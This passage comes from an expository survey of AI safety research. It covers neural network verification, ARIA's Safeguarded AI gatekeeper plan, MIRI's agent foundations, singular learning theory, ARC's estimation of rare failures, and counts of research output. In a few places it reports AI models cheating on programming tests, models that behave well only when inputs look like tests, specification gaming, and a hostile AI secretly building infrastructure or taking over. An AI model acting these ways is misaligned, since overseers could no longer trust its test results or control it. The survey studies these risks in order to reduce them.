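| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Generators of road scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 95% |

The percentages are a poor guide to difficulty in general because the people who proposed the photograph questions had removed many of the easy ones. Parameter counts can also be misleading, since the road-scene networks are large but only five input numbers vary.

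The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. In some of the 18 questions about it, only a single pixel can change. VGGNet-16 was also the largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and it has been a benchmark since 2022, so the maximum size has not increased in four years. GPT-3, from 2020, had almost 1,300 times as many parameters. Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, but the gap has surely not shrunk. Language models are also transformers, a design that is harder to verify than older ones. One benchmark in the competition uses two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and its proposers simplified even these.

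Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one such network classified 84% of the pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design scored 57% and 35%.

One language benchmark covers filters for chatbots, such as one that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies them. The benchmark's proposers generated reworded versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The tools had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produces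 the numbers, and a rewording the proposers did not generate may fall outside the box.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although one tool with a last-minute bug accounts for most of these cases. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions, so a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many of the methods, like Certigrad's proof, assume exact real-number arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline results can depend on how a computer rounds.

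### Proving that a plan is safe

Even if nobody can verify a network with billions of parameters, it may be possible to verify the plan it produces. This is one of the ideas in Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. David Dalrymple is a software engineer, and his co-authors include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Tan Zhi-Xuan and, from Reluplex, Clark Barrett. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

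- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the danger. Russell and colleagues had described verification in similar terms in 2015.

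Suppose a neural network steers the living-room robot along a path that passes 5 cm from a vase. In the world model, the steering at least halves the robot's distance from the path at every step, and then the wheels slip by up to 1 cm. The specification is that the robot never gets 5 cm off the path. If $d_t$ is its distance from the path after step $t$, then

$$d_{t+1} \le \tfrac{1}{2} d_t + 1$$

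If $d_t$ is at most 2, so is $d_{t+1}$. A robot that starts on the path therefore stays within 2 cm of it forever, and the verifier has to examine only one step to prove this. The condition "at most 2 cm" is called a certificate. Finding a certificate may take a long search, but checking one is easy. A tool like those in the competition may be able to check whether the steering network halves the distance, because the network is small.

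The proof does not guarantee the vase's safety if somebody has just mopped the floor. If the wheels slip by 3 cm at each step, the robot can be 5.25 cm off the path after three steps. The designer could make the guarantee more reliable by building slips of 3 cm into the world model from the start, but the robot would be less useful, because the verifier would reject this path and, in a crowded room, might reject every path.

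### Physics, biology and other people's servers

Wheel slip is easy to model compared with most of what an advanced AI could affect. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he argues, data about the starting conditions could hardly be accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

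Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that the basic laws of physics for everyday conditions are known, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Another commenter answered that knowing the laws is not enough. Physicists could not have used quantum theory alone to predict in detail how water freezes, because they chose their approximations by looking at experiments. Engineers often cope with what they can't model by building in a large safety margin.

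Omohundro's better reply is that people can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. His own aim, protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, is also narrower than proving that an advanced AI is safe. He wants to do this with, for example, software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. An untrusted AI could design these systems, as long as it supplied a proof that a simple, trusted program could check.

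This answers Dickson for software, where the designers make the rules, and partly for hardware, but it does not help much with biology. Another commenter raised a problem that remains even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists a large class of attacks. But suppose the program must not harm any other computer. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the program could damage every system it might reach. This is the problem of side effects from *Concrete Problems*, and better proof methods do not solve it.

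Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure, without verified hardware to restrain it. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar distinction in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He calls proofs about biology "wildly past the state of the art", since people do not yet know what much of human genetic material does. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". One of his reasons is that an approach that gives up generally capable AI could not compete with it.

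Others object on theoretical grounds. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour by rules has fundamental limits, and that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which makes them as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method is always fast. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out fast verification in practice. Verifying ReLU networks is just as hard in the worst case, and one benchmark in the competition consists of logic puzzles from this family rewritten as networks, but the tools now solve all the ACAS Xu problems in minutes.

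### ARIA's gatekeeper

By then, Dalrymple had persuaded the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to try the idea. He designed and directed its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output through only if it comes with a proof that a checker accepts. On an electricity grid, for example, an AI might propose how to balance supply and demand, and the gatekeeper would reject any proposal without a proof that the grid would stay stable.

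The programme had three parts. One would develop tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to train AI systems to use the tools. The third would try out the results in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He thought he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately, an option Dalrymple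 had not considered.

The £18 million went to the tools, and ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its trials in physical industries. The trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to customers than an all-purpose chatbot. ARIA had designed them on the assumption that "high-risk dual-use AI" might stay out of the public's reach. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong. Companies had already released the kind of AI that the gatekeeper was meant to hold back.

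Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, then replaced him as director, and he became an adviser. Her plan gives a second, political reason for the change: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Neither reason is that the mathematics had failed. But ARIA stopped before anyone had put a gatekeeper in charge of a powerful AI, so the programme has not answered Dickson either. The first plan was to use verification to restrict what advanced AI could do, whereas the new one is mainly to use it to protect the systems that an AI, or a person using one, might attack. This is close to Omohundro's position. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research area named "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one named "Trust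 Everything, Everywhere".

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification has already worked there. In an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often use the internet instead of dedicated wires. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team tries to break into each system, which is a good test of whether the specification left something out.

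### Millions of lines of proof

HACMS did not lead to widespread use of verified software, largely because proofs took so much work. HACMS used seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years. According to Ammann, the effort has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system. Her plan assumes that AI will change this.

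The best evidence that it can comes from mathematics. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

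For comparison, a team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to complete a computer-checked proof of just one early step in the classification, a theorem that Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963. The team finished in 2012.

People still did a good deal of the work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, several of them mathematicians, and describe giving the agents an initial blueprint. The project also uncovered mistakes, most of them minor, such as misprints. But in 34 places Axiom had to depart noticeably from the published record, and one published argument had a problem that required a different approach.

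Dalrymple's forecast has therefore held up, at least for writing proofs. AI companies developed the skill without ARIA's £18 million.

AI has also begun to write the verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, answering 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, which several universities had been developing for years, answered 3,164. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

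But the two achievements require different kinds of trust. The competition does not require a proof that others can check when Vibecheck reports that a network is robust, so users have to trust millions of calculations by a program that an AI wrote. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. The competition's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

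The kernel could also be useful in training. Dalrymple points out that it is much harder to fool than ordinary programming tests, such as those Anthropic's models learned to cheat on, because a model has to prove its code correct in every case, not only the tested ones.

### The parts a kernel cannot check

A model can still exploit the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the kernel will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. That one extra condition is enough for sorting, but the specification for a firewall needs many more, and an omission may be much harder to notice.

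The classification of finite simple groups is an ideal case in this respect. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip most of the 43.1 million lines and read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what a finite simple group is. The theorem also needs no world model, because no measurement could make it false. Software is fairly close to this ideal, but the designer has to describe the hardware and the attacker correctly. "Do not harm anyone" has no agreed definition, and verifying it would require a world model that includes people.

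Easier proofs therefore shift work to the specifications and assumptions. Ammann writes that, as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme spends part of its money on software that helps people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a draft would allow. AI can help with this too, but an AI that drafts both the specification and the proof could make the same mistake in each.

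One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of harm relative to the system doing nothing. But doing nothing can itself cause damage, which is also a problem for the side-effect penalties in *Concrete Problems*. If a controller is already running an electricity grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout, and a specification that compared every action with a blackout would allow almost anything. The designer therefore has to choose a better baseline. Under her plan, social scientists and the people affected would decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable.

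## Theoretical alignment research after the turn, 2017 to 2026

Formal verification had its own conferences and customers, regardless of what people in AI safety thought of it, whereas agent foundations had little institutional support outside MIRI. The future of agent foundations after 2016 therefore depended mostly on MIRI's decisions. MIRI (2017) announced that it would continue its agent foundations work and start new research directions, which soon became its largest project.

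### An alternative to gradient descent

Gradient descent trains nearly all neural networks by adjusting their weights little by little to reduce the error. It works without anyone knowing what the weights come to represent. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which people could understand from the start. The replacement had to be about as widely applicable as gradient descent, but it didn't have to be as fast or efficient. Soares warned that the new algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

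This theoretical work involved a lot of programming. MIRI recruited engineers, built software to test its intuitions, and wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic. The purpose was still what Soares called "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, while today a student can learn to avoid the mistake. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about ideas such as "aiming" a powerful AI at a task.

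MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default, largely because it feared they might help somebody build dangerous AI. Soares, for instance, mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. He gave no details and said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and they thought AGI might arrive before it could affect how people built it. Lack of money probably wasn't a cause, since MIRI spent more than $7.4 million that year, compared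 with a budget of about $2 million in 2016.

Because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders can't tell which of the three explanations is right, and the failure is weak evidence about whether an alternative to deep learning is possible. It does count against Soares's hope in 2016 that basic research might change which kind of AI came first.

Some theoretical work continued in public. Of the work it published in 2020, MIRI was most interested in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without a fixed boundary between agent and surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can lead to confident mistakes if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, and an agent smaller than its world can't list every possibility. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions and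 having the agent choose the action with the best worst case.

Suppose that crossing the rug safely is worth 10 to the living-room robot, slipping is worth −20, and taking a detour is worth 1. The robot knows only that the chance of slipping is between 10% and 40%, so the expected value of crossing is between −2 and 7. A Bayesian robot that settled on 25% would calculate an expected value of 2.5 and cross. An infra-Bayesian robot compares the lowest expected value, −2, with the 1 it would get from the detour, and takes the detour.

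### The end of the team

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time. It had also been surprised during 2023 by how seriously politicians and the public took the risk of extinction. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI thought this would very probably fail too, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

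That June, MIRI reported in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work" yielding significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funds before deciding to part ways.

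A reader on LessWrong found this odd. A pause in AI development helps by giving people time to solve the problem, so an organisation that campaigns for one has a reason to support research on it. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leaders were still open to funding alignment research, but didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

Abram Demski was one of the researchers who lost their posts, as he described in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The decision process, and then grant and job applications, had used up much of his research time that year. By August he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding, so he opened a Patreon page where readers could pay for his research directly. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly what he had been doing, and he mostly planned to.

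Demski also had doubts about secrecy. People at MIRI had assumed that a good enough discovery would somehow make a difference, but it was never clear to him how. He thought secret research went more slowly because nobody outside could respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. His account gives some support to the first of Soares's three explanations, that MIRI had carried out its big project badly, but he was writing about MIRI's secret work in general.

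In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, said the agent foundations team had felt like "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

### How many weights a network really uses

Other theorists studied what gradient descent produces. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in general, and since 2023 the non-profit Timaeus and the mathematician Daniel Murfet have applied it to AI safety.

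A large network can fit its training data about equally well with many different settings of its weights. Two such settings may behave very differently on new inputs, so it matters which one training finds. Watanabe's theory compares whole regions of possible settings. Suppose a learner starts with some probability for every setting and updates by Bayes' rule on $n$ examples. Each region then has a free energy, and its probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so a region with lower free energy is more likely. For large $n$,

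$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region, and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient.

The second term comes from the volume of settings whose loss is close to the lowest. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a setting by $e^{-n}$ for each unit by which its loss exceeds the lowest, so only settings within about $1/n$ of the lowest loss keep a non-negligible probability. Their volume shrinks roughly as $(1/n)^\lambda$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \ln n$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ therefore measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for a good fit gets stricter.

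Suppose a network has just two weights, multiplying its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the right answer is always twice the input. Every setting with $ab = 2$ fits perfectly, including $a=1, b=2$ and $a=4, b=0.5$, so the best settings form a curve. The loss grows with the square of the distance from that curve. If the permitted loss falls to a hundredth of its value, the strip of good settings becomes a tenth as wide, which makes $\lambda$ one half. A straight line with a slope and an intercept has only one best setting. The patch of good settings around it becomes a tenth as wide in both directions, so its area falls to a hundredth and $\lambda$ is 1. Both models have two parameters, but the network's output depends only on the product $ab$. In ordinary statistical models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and in neural networks it can be far smaller.

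The formula also predicts when learning will switch from one solution to another. The table gives the free energy of two invented regions.

| Examples | Simple solution ($L=0.11$, $\lambda=2$) | Complex solution ($L=0.10$, $\lambda=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 + 14 = 124 | 100 + 69 = 169 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 18 = 1,118 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 |

With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is far more probable than the complex one, although it fits them less well. The complex solution becomes more probable at around 7,100 examples, and by 10,000 it is more than 100 billion times as likely as the simple one.

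Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for such transitions in 2024 by estimating $\lambda$ repeatedly while they trained a small language model. Changes in $\lambda$ divided training into stages that roughly matched what the model was learning. The model first learned which words often follow one another, then longer common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Einar Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of $\lambda$ with how far they could compress the Pythia language models, and found the two closely related. Compression is a useful check on $\lambda$ because it measures complexity independently.

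The theory describes Bayesian learning with a large amount of data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the weights. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones, and the estimate depends on how they set up the sampling. A low $\lambda$ doesn't indicate good behaviour, since cheating may well be the simpler solution.

### Predicting a network without running it

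Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theoretical work addresses a different weakness of testing. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion billion uses, no realistic number of test runs will reveal it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a case where an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each true for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs in total, compared with about $10^{18}$ to observe a catastrophe directly.

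Real networks won't divide so neatly. ARC expects a full explanation to be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, so another program would process it. The project differs from interpretability, which usually aims at human understanding, and from verification, because its result is an estimate rather than a proof.

ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, without formally defining the word. Mike Winer of ARC describes the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network accepts $2^n$ different inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs, keeps the predicted average of 0 for the rest and returns $100/2^n$.

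This looks perverse, and the estimate may be badly wrong. ARC answers that if the network really always returns 1, there is a reason in its structure, and the estimator needs to be given that reason. Keeping the estimate unchanged despite the network's record makes more sense if the model may be deceptive. A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test can have a perfect record, and people can then learn very little from that record about what the model will do outside the tests.

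ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$, $\pi$ for an explanation about as long as the network's own description, and $G$ for the estimator. In its simplest form, the conjecture is that for every network there is a $\pi$ with

$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - E[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$$

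in about the time it takes to run $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have on average. This version has a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by dividing the input into two parts and requiring good estimates for random values of one part, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers in advance.

ARC has shown that something like this works for untrained networks with random weights. The two-neuron brake network from the discussion of verification illustrates the method. Suppose the sensor readings follow bell curves around 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum and difference then follow bell curves too. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, and a standard formula gives the resulting averages, about 1.50 and 0.60. The network's average output is their difference,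 0.90, which this method finds without running the network on any readings. Running it only on the average readings would give 1, which overestimates the average output.

This gets harder with more layers, because a bell curve with its negative half cut off is no longer a bell curve. The method therefore passes a list of cumulants from layer to layer. The low-order cumulants are averages, variances and correlations, and the higher ones describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. A longer list gives a better estimate but takes more computing.

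In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that a network's expected output can be estimated about $n$ times faster than by sampling, where $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer. The theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and high accuracy, and it covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial. In experiments with ordinary ReLU networks of four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed. It often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised the code.

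The result for rare events matters more for safety. With the computing needed for $N$ sample runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). That many samples would most likely have included no such event. A developer could also train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that had never happened in training. ARC has tried this only on a simple task, where it did not beat ordinary training.

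### Deep networks and trained networks

In 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve on its algorithms, and for the main part of the first phase it raised the number of hidden layers to 32. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a digest that one participant wrote with help from language models, one entrant found that ARC's own method was unstable at 32 layers and that each doubling of the number of layers multiplied its error by a larger factor, rising from 3.1 to 11.8. Most of the best documented entries ran random or carefully chosen inputs through the network, which ARC had hoped to avoid. But the teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, so the best method may have been quite different. The growing error is a serious problem for ARC's larger aim, because big language models have dozens of layers.

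Training is a bigger obstacle because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would omit them without some indication that they matter. ARC wants to update an explanation alongside the weights at every training step. Starting from the finished weights might be hopeless, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can recover how it works. By 2025 ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last layer of weights. But Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

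David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, had raised a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He argued that explaining anything interesting requires an account of how limited capacity is divided among everything that matters, and that nobody knew how to give one. A year later, a reply from ARC's side conceded that the plan had been unclear at the time, but said the newer version no longer seemed to need such an account.

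Christiano had meanwhile led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he announced that he was back as executive director. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds to ARC's other assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and suggests that the work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are one man's guesses, and they are modest given that he was recruiting staff when he published them. He also expects that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

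### Conferences and public money

Theorists now have their own conferences on the mathematics of alignment, the ILIAD series, which began in 2024 and draws more than 100 people. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, in Berkeley in August 2026, according to its announcement. The conference topics included singular learning theory, agent foundations and ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Iliad also runs a smaller series on agency alone. It expected about 35 people at Agent Foundations 2026, at Carnegie Mellon University in March, according to the announcement for that event.

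The research groups are also small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's regular survey of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work full-time on ARC's approach.

Governments have also begun to pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners in several countries. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that joined it in February 2026, with $165,000 each for a year and the possibility of a second. All four draw on mathematics or physics, and none is about an idealised agent in MIRI's sense:

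- Bei Jiang wants to estimate failure rates too small for ordinary testing to detect. This is ARC's problem, but Jiang will use standard statistical tools for rare events.
- Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to misbehave.
- Yonatan Kahn will use simulated data from particle physics, where researchers know the true answer, to test theories of how networks learn.
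- Zhijing Jin will use game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together.

Jin's project is the closest to the older theory, since the Future of Life Institute had also funded game theory in 2015.

### What remains of the 2013 programme

Researchers still work on three of the original problems in almost the same form. Decision theory and logical induction were on the programme of Agent Foundations 2026. Demski still works mainly on the problem of trusting a successor, under MIRI's old name for it, "tiling agents". He asks when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe, and has widened the question to include when people can justifiably trust an AI.

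Kosoy and Appel continue to work, in a different form, on the problem of how an agent can model a world larger than itself. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and another researcher to work on the mathematics of safe learning while MIRI was moving away from the subject. Research on off switches and on learning human values is now done largely by people who experiment on language models.

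## Papers, people and money by research tradition, 2015 to 2026

Enough researchers now work on the mathematics of alignment to fill a conference of more than 100 people, while AI companies employ several times as many people to train and test language models. Four datasets provide figures for comparing the traditions. Their makers built them for other purposes and define AI safety research differently, so the figures need some explanation.

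### Four datasets

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They chose eleven subjects, among them value alignment, reward hacking, explainability, fairness, privacy and AI ethics, and adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the papers in their samples were relevant. They left out verifiability, and with it formal verification, because they could not find search terms that worked well enough.

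Among the four datasets, only their list of common keywords compares particular AI techniques. Deep learning comes first with 1,910 papers, followed by decision trees with 1,017, fuzzy systems (which reason with degrees of truth) with 929, genetic algorithms (which improve solutions by imitating evolution) with 738, and knowledge-based systems with 636. A paper can have several keywords, so these counts can overlap. The list also combines all years, so it cannot show a decline. It includes a good deal of applied work. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and a decision tree that a doctor can read may well count as research on explainability.

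For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read papers as well as counting them. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from influential works. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not motivated by safety or that applied only to one narrow use. They left out most work without peer review, including everything on forums such as LessWrong.

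The largest group of papers tested new algorithms in experiments, for example classifiers that cope with mislabelled data. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risk they addressed. The rarest of the eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, both of which MIRI used to study.

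Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most detailed source for recent work and covers the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into research agendas and, for most agendas, estimates how many people work on them full-time. It includes forum posts, where much theoretical work appears, but leaves out policy, misuse and security. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda.

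The fourth dataset is one person's table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant. The same person also searched arXiv for papers on 23 research directions, and ran a combined search to count each safety paper only once.

### Papers on arXiv

The combined search finds 351 safety papers in 2021, 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025, an elevenfold increase in four years. Over the same period, papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose about 71-fold, from 25 to 1,777. Papers on interpretability rose about 9.5-fold, from 69 to 657, slightly less than the increase in safety papers. For every 100 safety papers, there were 7 on RLHF and 20 on interpretability in 2021, compared with 47 and 17 in 2025. These are ratios rather than shares, because the searches were separate and the safety search may not include every RLHF paper.

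The field probably grew more slowly than the increase in papers suggests. The number of safety papers rose by 74% between 2024 and 2025 alone, whereas Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. Each researcher may be writing more papers, but researchers may also have become more willing to describe their work as safety. Arb Research's own list probably overstates growth too. It grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025 because, its compilers explain, "we looked harder and the field has grown".

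### Outputs and staff in 2025

Arb Research does not publish totals for whole traditions, but its lists can be added up. They contain 772 outputs, excluding the separate lists for each company, which overlap with the rest.

| Kind of work | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (tests of models and attacks on them) | 183 | 24% |
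| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AIs, and AI in society | 62 | 8% |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 | 0.6% |
| Scientist AI and brain-like AI | 8 | 1% |

The shares are approximate because some papers appear under more than one heading, and each list is a selection. Of the 65 theoretical outputs, 20 are close to MIRI's original programme: ten on agent foundations, four on trusting a successor, and six from the mathematical research that Vanessa Kosoy leads. Another five follow ARC's approach. Probabilistic programming has no separate heading. The most closely related outputs are the five on assistance games and the two on Scientist AI.

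Experimental work accounts for a larger share of staff than of outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models according to what they produce, as in RLHF, but it lists only 43 research outputs from them. Kosoy's programme has three people and six outputs. Staff who improve a company's product seldom have to publish their work, so theory's share of staff is smaller than its 8% share of outputs.

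The estimates for separate interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 people. Those for theory add up to between 14 and 73, excluding agent foundations, for which Arb Research gives no figure. These are guesses, and a person who works on two agendas may be counted twice. Even so, the lowest total for interpretability is about five times the highest for theory. Guaranteed safe AI has an estimated 10 to 100 people, so it may have more than all the theoretical agendas together, although it has only five outputs.

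However, Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies.

### A falling share and a falling amount

A tradition can lose most of its share of a field without losing a single researcher. The change in its share depends on two growth rates:

$$\frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}} = \frac{\text{growth of the tradition}}{\text{growth of the field}}$$

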